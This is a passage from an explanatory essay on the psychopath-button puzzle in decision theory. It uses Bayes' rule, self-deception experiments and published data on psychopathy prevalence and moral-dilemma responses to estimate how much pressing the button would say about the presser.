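Between those extremes, the shift depends on the likelihood ratio. Write λ for a/b. Bayes' rule then becomes

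q = λπ / (1 + (λ − 1)π).

When π is small and λ is above 1, raising π slightly raises q by more, so the gap between them widens. It stops widening when both rise at the same rate, which happens when

λ / (1 + (λ − 1)π)² = 1, or π = 1/(1 + √λ).

At that prior, q equals 1 − π. For λ = 9, the largest shift is from 25% to 75%, with the odds going from 1:3 to 3:1. The next table keeps λ at 9.

| Prior (π) | After the choice (q) | Shift in percentage points |
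|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.8 |
| 1% | 8.3% | 7.3 |
| 10% | 50% | 40 |
| 25% | 75% | 50 |
| 50% | 90% | 40 |
| 90% | 98.8% | 8.8 |

The same act changes a person's self-image most when the trait is fairly unlikely but far from ruled out. For press rates of 90% and 5%, λ is 18, and the largest shift is from 19% to 81%. Paul's prior of 1% is well below 19%, so he would learn comparatively little about himself if he used Bayes' rule correctly. If he confused q with a, he would think that pressing raised his probability of being a psychopath from 1% to 90%. Inverse confusion therefore exaggerates the self-signal most when the trait is rare.

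The formula describes the change that one act brings, but a person who is choosing compares two acts. The motive to avoid pressing depends on the gap between q and r, since the starting self-image is the same either way. If μ is the likelihood ratio for refraining, (1 − a)/(1 − b), this gap is widest at

π = 1/(1 + √(λμ)).

Suppose 90% of psychopaths and 10% of other people would press the button. Pressing then multiplies a person's odds of being a psychopath by 9, and refraining divides them by 9. The gap between the two resulting probabilities is widest at a prior of 50%, where pressing would raise the probability to 90% and refraining would lower it to 10%. The prior at which a person's self-image can change most can differ from the prior at which it most strongly motivates his choice.

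### How much people believe their own signals

The conclusion people draw from their own act also depends on whether they notice their motive. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe two rules. Under the face-value rule, people read their act as if only outcome utility had influenced it, so someone who stays in the water infers that the cold doesn't bother him much. Under the rational rule, he discounts that evidence because he takes into account his wish for good news.

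Discounting lowers the likelihood ratio. Suppose a flattering act comes naturally to 90% of people with a good trait and 10% of people without it. If someone with a 25% prior probability of having the trait performs the act, that probability rises to 75%. If people without the trait start imitating the act until 45% of them perform it, the likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 2, and the same act raises the probability only to 40%.

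People can still have this motive even when the act persuades nobody. If everyone performs the act, doing so doesn't change the prior, but failing to do so would still look like proof of lacking the trait. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec give the example of a student who keeps announcing that she will finish her dissertation on time. She may not believe it, but she goes on saying it because saying the opposite would be all too believable.

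The model fits one detail of the cold-water experiment. A sizeable minority of the students later admitted that they had tried to influence the test, and these students discounted the good sign they had produced and were pessimistic about their hearts.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec tested the model on 85 students at Princeton. In the first phase, the students classified 100 Korean characters, which none of them could read, as more "male-like" or "female-like". The correct answer was whatever most members of an earlier group had said, and each correct answer earned two cents. In the second phase, they saw the same characters in a new order. They guessed whether each character would be male or female before it appeared, then classified it again after seeing it. Each correct guess and each correct classification earned two cents.

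A student who had guessed "male" and then saw a female-looking character could admit the mistake or persuade herself that the character looked male. Changing her classification couldn't make the guess correct, but it could cost her two cents. Some students could win a $40 bonus for accurate classifications, and others for accurate guesses. The second group had a stronger reason to want to believe their guesses were right.

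People also change their minds at random, so the experimenters compared changes that made the earlier guess look right with changes that made it look wrong.

| Bonus for | Changed to agree with the guess | Changed to disagree with the guess | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate classifications | 18.3% of trials | 11.7% | 6.6 points |
| Accurate guesses | 23.4% | 8.6% | 14.8 points |

The difference was more than twice as large when the bonus rewarded guesses. Students who deceived themselves moderately were the most confident, which the researchers take as a sign that they were unaware of doing so. The experiment shows that people will give up small amounts of money for good news they produced themselves. But the news was about a lucky guess, with a prior close to 50%, not a rare and lasting trait.

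The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole developed a related model that divides a person into earlier and later selves. The later self remembers what the earlier self did but not why. A man who gave to charity mainly to improve his opinion of himself may later remember only the gift and take it as evidence that he is generous. Forgetting the motive keeps λ high, so the act continues to move him from π to q.

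The students in the cold-water experiment could go on believing for years that their hearts were healthy, but pressing the button would immediately end any mistaken belief Paul had about being a psychopath. If he is one, he dies. If he survives, he knows that he isn't one, and the probability that he is falls to zero whatever q was. He has reason to care about q because pressing could kill him.

When Egan asks readers whether they would press the button, answering "yes" can't kill them, but it suggests something about what kind of people they are. A reader might therefore say "no" partly to avoid thinking of himself as someone who would press, even if he judged the risk to be small. None of these experiments tested readers of the puzzle, so we don't know how much of the intuition against pressing comes from this motive. Asking some people whether *Paul* should press and others whether *they*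 would might help to separate this motive from their opinion about the danger.

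## What data on psychopathy and harmful choices imply

The base rate and press rates in Paul's population of 10,000 are invented, and no study has measured who would press the button. But psychologists have estimated how common psychopathy is and tested whether people with more psychopathic traits are more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. Their results allow a rough estimate of q for someone who endorses a harmful choice.

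### How common psychopathy is

*Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García et al., 2021) pooled 15 studies of 11,497 adults and estimated that 4.5% were psychopaths, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6% to 7.9%. Prevalence in the individual samples ranged from 0% to 21%.

Part of the spread comes from the instrument. With the standard one, the Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), an assessor uses an interview and case files to score a person from 0 to 2 on each of 20 items. Researchers usually call someone a psychopath if they score at least 30 out of 40. The average was 1.2% in studies that used the PCL-R or its short version and 5.4% in studies that used other instruments, mostly self-report questionnaires. The average also varied with the sample, from 1.9% for people in the community to 8.1% for university students and 12.9% for workers in three organisations.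 When Sanz-García and colleagues considered the instrument and the sample together, only the sample had a statistically significant effect, though the instrument came close.

Newer figures are lower. Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*, gave a personality questionnaire to 682 people and applied six definitions of psychopathy to the answers. Averaged across the six definitions, 0.55% of people met the strict version and another 1.65% met only a looser one. They also averaged the prevalence in three earlier community studies that used the PCL-R or its short version with the strict cut-off, and got 0.27%.

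Any cut-off for psychopathy is partly a choice, because people have psychopathic traits to varying degrees. Berluti, Ploe and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Correlates of Psychopathy in the General Population*, found that scores in a representative sample of 289 American adults followed a normal distribution, or bell curve. In such a distribution, about 2.3% of people score more than two standard deviations above the mean and 6.7% score more than one and a half above it. Lowering the cut-off from two standard deviations to one and a half therefore nearly triples the number of people classified as psychopaths.

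Paul's prior could therefore reasonably be 0.27%, 1.2% or 4.5%, depending on which definition of psychopath the button uses. In a population of 10,000, that means 27, 120 or 450 psychopaths.

### Psychopathic traits and moral dilemmas

In the best-known dilemma of this kind, a runaway train will kill five workmen unless you push a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. As many as 90% of people refuse to push him. Bartels and Pizarro (2011), in *The mismeasure of morals*, gave 208 undergraduates 14 such dilemmas and a 30-item psychopathy questionnaire. Students with higher psychopathy scores tended to favour the sacrifice more, with a correlation of 0.38 across all the dilemmas and 0.20 for the footbridge. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) Only the minority of students with high scores preferred the harmful option overall.

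Later evidence suggests a weaker link. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. The average correlation with psychopathy was 0.16 for sacrificial dilemmas and 0.26 in studies that reported a total score over different kinds of dilemma. When they also included questionnaires about moral reasoning, published studies averaged 0.18 and unpublished ones 0.03. That gap narrowly missed statistical significance, but it suggests the published correlations may be somewhat too high.

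Most of these participants were students or members of the public. Only two of the dilemma studies used the PCL-R, both with male offenders. One found a correlation of 0.33 among 48 men and the other 0.02 among 32. The combined correlation was 0.19, which was not statistically significant. Bartels and Pizarro suggest that offenders may hide unusual answers because they fear consequences for their treatment or imprisonment. If so, these studies underestimate the link among people who meet the clinical definition.

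Choosing the sacrifice can mean that a person cares strongly about saving lives or that killing someone doesn't trouble them much. To separate the two, researchers add dilemmas in which the harm would not produce a better outcome overall. Someone who objects strongly to causing harm will refuse in both kinds of dilemma, whereas someone who cares mainly about outcomes will accept the harm only when it does more good. *Do High Psychopaths Care More about Moral Consequences than Low Psychopaths* (2020) applied this method to 869 people in China. Psychopathy correlated at 0.12 with the usual dilemma score, −0.15 with the objection to harm and −0.02 with concern for outcomes. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review of research with a related method, describes the link between psychopathy and weaker sensitivity to moral norms as very robust. Some of the studies it covers also linked psychopathy to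 weaker sensitivity to consequences, but others did not.

*‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2015) found a correlation of 0.29 between endorsing the sacrifice and primary psychopathy, the callous and unemotional side of the trait. *Effects of Primary and Secondary Psychopathy on Deontological and Utilitarian Response Tendencies* (2022) reports that other studies have had conflicting results on whether this side or the impulsive side matters more.

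These findings help explain why b is so large in dilemmas. Bartels and Pizarro point out that people with higher working memory capacity and people who deliberate more are also more likely to approve of the sacrifice. Callousness is only one reason to approve, and people who aren't callous can do so because the sacrifice saves more lives.

The wording of the question also matters. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) studied 102 students. Those with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would make the sacrifice, but no more likely to call it acceptable. Egan asks readers whether they would press the button, which is closer to asking whether they would make the sacrifice.

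### Estimating q

Let a and b now be the rates at which psychopaths and other people endorse a harmful choice. As a purely hypothetical example, suppose that a is 60%, b is 40% and the prior is 1.2%. Of 10,000 people, 120 are psychopaths and 72 of them endorse the choice. So do 3,952 of the other 9,880, which gives

q = 72 / (72 + 3,952) = 1.8%.

Endorsing the choice raises the probability that someone is a psychopath from 1.2% to 1.8%. With Bales's payoffs, an act that implies a 1.8% probability of psychopathy has an expected value of +3.2 under evidential decision theory (EDT).

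The studies report correlations rather than a and b, but a simple model can convert a correlation, ρ, into values for a and b. The model assumes that psychopathy scores and people's inclination to choose harm both follow normal distributions. One example is the footbridge case, where about 10% of people push, with a ρ of 0.26.

1. If psychopaths are the top 1.2% of scorers, the cut-off is 2.26 standard deviations above the mean, and the average psychopath is 2.60 above it.
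2. Their inclination to choose harm is on average 0.26 × 2.60 = 0.68 standard deviations above the mean.
3. A person has to be 1.28 standard deviations above the mean in that inclination to be among the 10% who push. About 27% of psychopaths are.
4. Since q = πa/p, where p is now the share of everyone who makes the choice, q is 1.2% × 27% / 10%, or about 3.2%.

The next table repeats the calculation for other priors and correlations, keeping the share who push at 10%. The last column gives the highest possible q at each prior, which would require every psychopath to push.

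| Prior (π) | q if ρ = 0.16 | q if ρ = 0.26 | q if ρ = 0.38 | Highest possible q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.7% |
| 1.2% | 2.3% | 3.2% | 4.5% | 12% |
| 4.5% | 7.6% | 10.1% | 13.7% | 45% |

For a choice that 40% of people make, the same three correlations and a prior of 1.2% imply that *a* is between 57% and 79% and *q* is between 1.7% and 2.4%. The hypothetical 60% is therefore plausible.

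Whether EDT and CDT conflict here depends more on the prior than on the correlation. With Bales's payoffs, the break-even probability is 5%, so both theories favour acting throughout the first two rows. They conflict in the last row because the prior is just below 5% and q is above it. The conflict therefore depends mainly on how broadly we define psychopathy.

Measurement error in questionnaires and dilemmas usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is. But even if the true correlation were 0.6, well above the highest correlation in any dilemma study in the meta-analysis, q would be only about 8% at the 1.2% prior.

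The last column doesn't depend on the model, because a can't exceed 100% and so q can't exceed π/p. If 10% of people would push the stranger and 4.5% are psychopaths, most of those who would push aren't psychopaths, whatever the correlation.

### Why a higher average score is not a diagnosis

Columbia Business School's *Antisocial Personality Traits Predict Utilitarian Responses to Moral Dilemmas* (2011), a press release about Bartels and Pizarro's study, reports that the people least prone to moral errors "also possess a set of prototypically immoral psychological characteristics". The "errors" are refusals to make the sacrifice, judged by a standard that Bartels and Pizarro were criticising. Bartels and Pizarro write that their questionnaire can't show that any of the students reached clinical levels, and that the traits are unlikely to describe most supporters of utilitarianism. A reader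 of the press release could easily miss this and conclude that most people who would push the stranger are psychopaths.

A group can have a raised average score for psychopathy even if most of its members are not psychopaths. With a correlation of 0.38 between psychopathy and the inclination to choose harm, the 10% of people most inclined to choose harm score on average 0.67 standard deviations above the mean for psychopathy, while the cut-off for the top 1.2% is 2.26. If psychopathy were height, with a standard deviation of 7 cm, the people who push the button would on average be about 5 cm taller than the population mean, and a psychopath would be at least 16 cm taller. A few of the people who push would be that tall, but most would not be close.

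### A measured q for killing

Answers to dilemmas have no real consequences, but researchers have a comparable figure for a real act. Sanz-García and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bryanna Fox and Matt DeLisi in which 27.8% of homicide offenders scored at least 30 on the PCL-R. This figure is a direct estimate of q, not one derived from a and b. About 72% of homicide offenders are not psychopaths by that cutoff.

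With a prior of 1.2%, the likelihood ratio for homicide is

(27.8/72.2) / (1.2/98.8) = 32,

compared with less than 4 for the footbridge at the same prior, even with a correlation of 0.38. Homicide is much stronger evidence because so few ordinary people commit it. This doesn't require most psychopaths to kill. If 1 adult in 1,000 were a homicide offender, only about 2.3% of psychopaths would be. Someone who reversed the conditional probability here would *underestimate* q.

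If pressing the button were like homicide, q would be 27.8%, and pressing would be worth −22.8 under EDT and +3.8 under CDT. The theories would conflict, but Paul would still expect to survive, so Egan's explanation of why pressing is irrational would not apply.

The figure of 32 probably overstates how strongly killing alone indicates psychopathy. Three PCL-R items cover juvenile delinquency, parole revocation and criminal versatility, so a criminal record helps a person reach the cut-off. In the North American norms, 15.7% of male prisoners reach 30 points, and the odds of reaching 30 are only about twice as high for homicide offenders. Much of the evidence for psychopathy therefore comes from being an offender at all.

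### How far the button differs from the dilemmas

The estimates of q from dilemmas extend a pattern found among students and the public to the most psychopathic 1% or so of people, who are rare in those samples. If the link is stronger at that extreme than in the middle, a is too low. People may also act differently from how they answer, since they can say they would push a stranger without having to touch him.

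The button also differs from Bartels and Pizarro's dilemmas, which sacrifice one person to save about five from imminent death. In a country of 50 million adults with a prior of 1.2%, Paul would kill 600,000 people, none of whom is about to kill anyone as far as he knows. Many people who would divert a train would refuse to press the button, which would lower b. Psychopaths might refuse less often, and q would then be higher than the dilemmas suggest.

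But a could also be lower, because the person choosing faces a different risk. In nine of the 14 dilemmas, the person choosing will die with the rest of the group unless someone is sacrificed. The correlations with psychopathy in those nine range from 0.21 to 0.37 and average 0.27. In the other five, the person choosing is in no danger, and the correlations range from 0.06 to 0.22 and average 0.15. The two sets differ in other ways, but the pattern is what we would expect if psychopathic people were more willing to sacrifice someone partly because it would save their own lives.

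Pressing the button never saves the presser's life, and it kills him if he is a psychopath. A callous, self-interested man who suspects he is a psychopath therefore has a good reason not to press it. If enough psychopaths recognised themselves as such, psychopaths might press less often than other people. If 2% of psychopaths (a) and 5% of other people (b) pressed, and the prior was 1.2%, the probability that a presser is a psychopath (q) would be about 0.5%. Pressing would then be evidence that Paul is not a psychopath.
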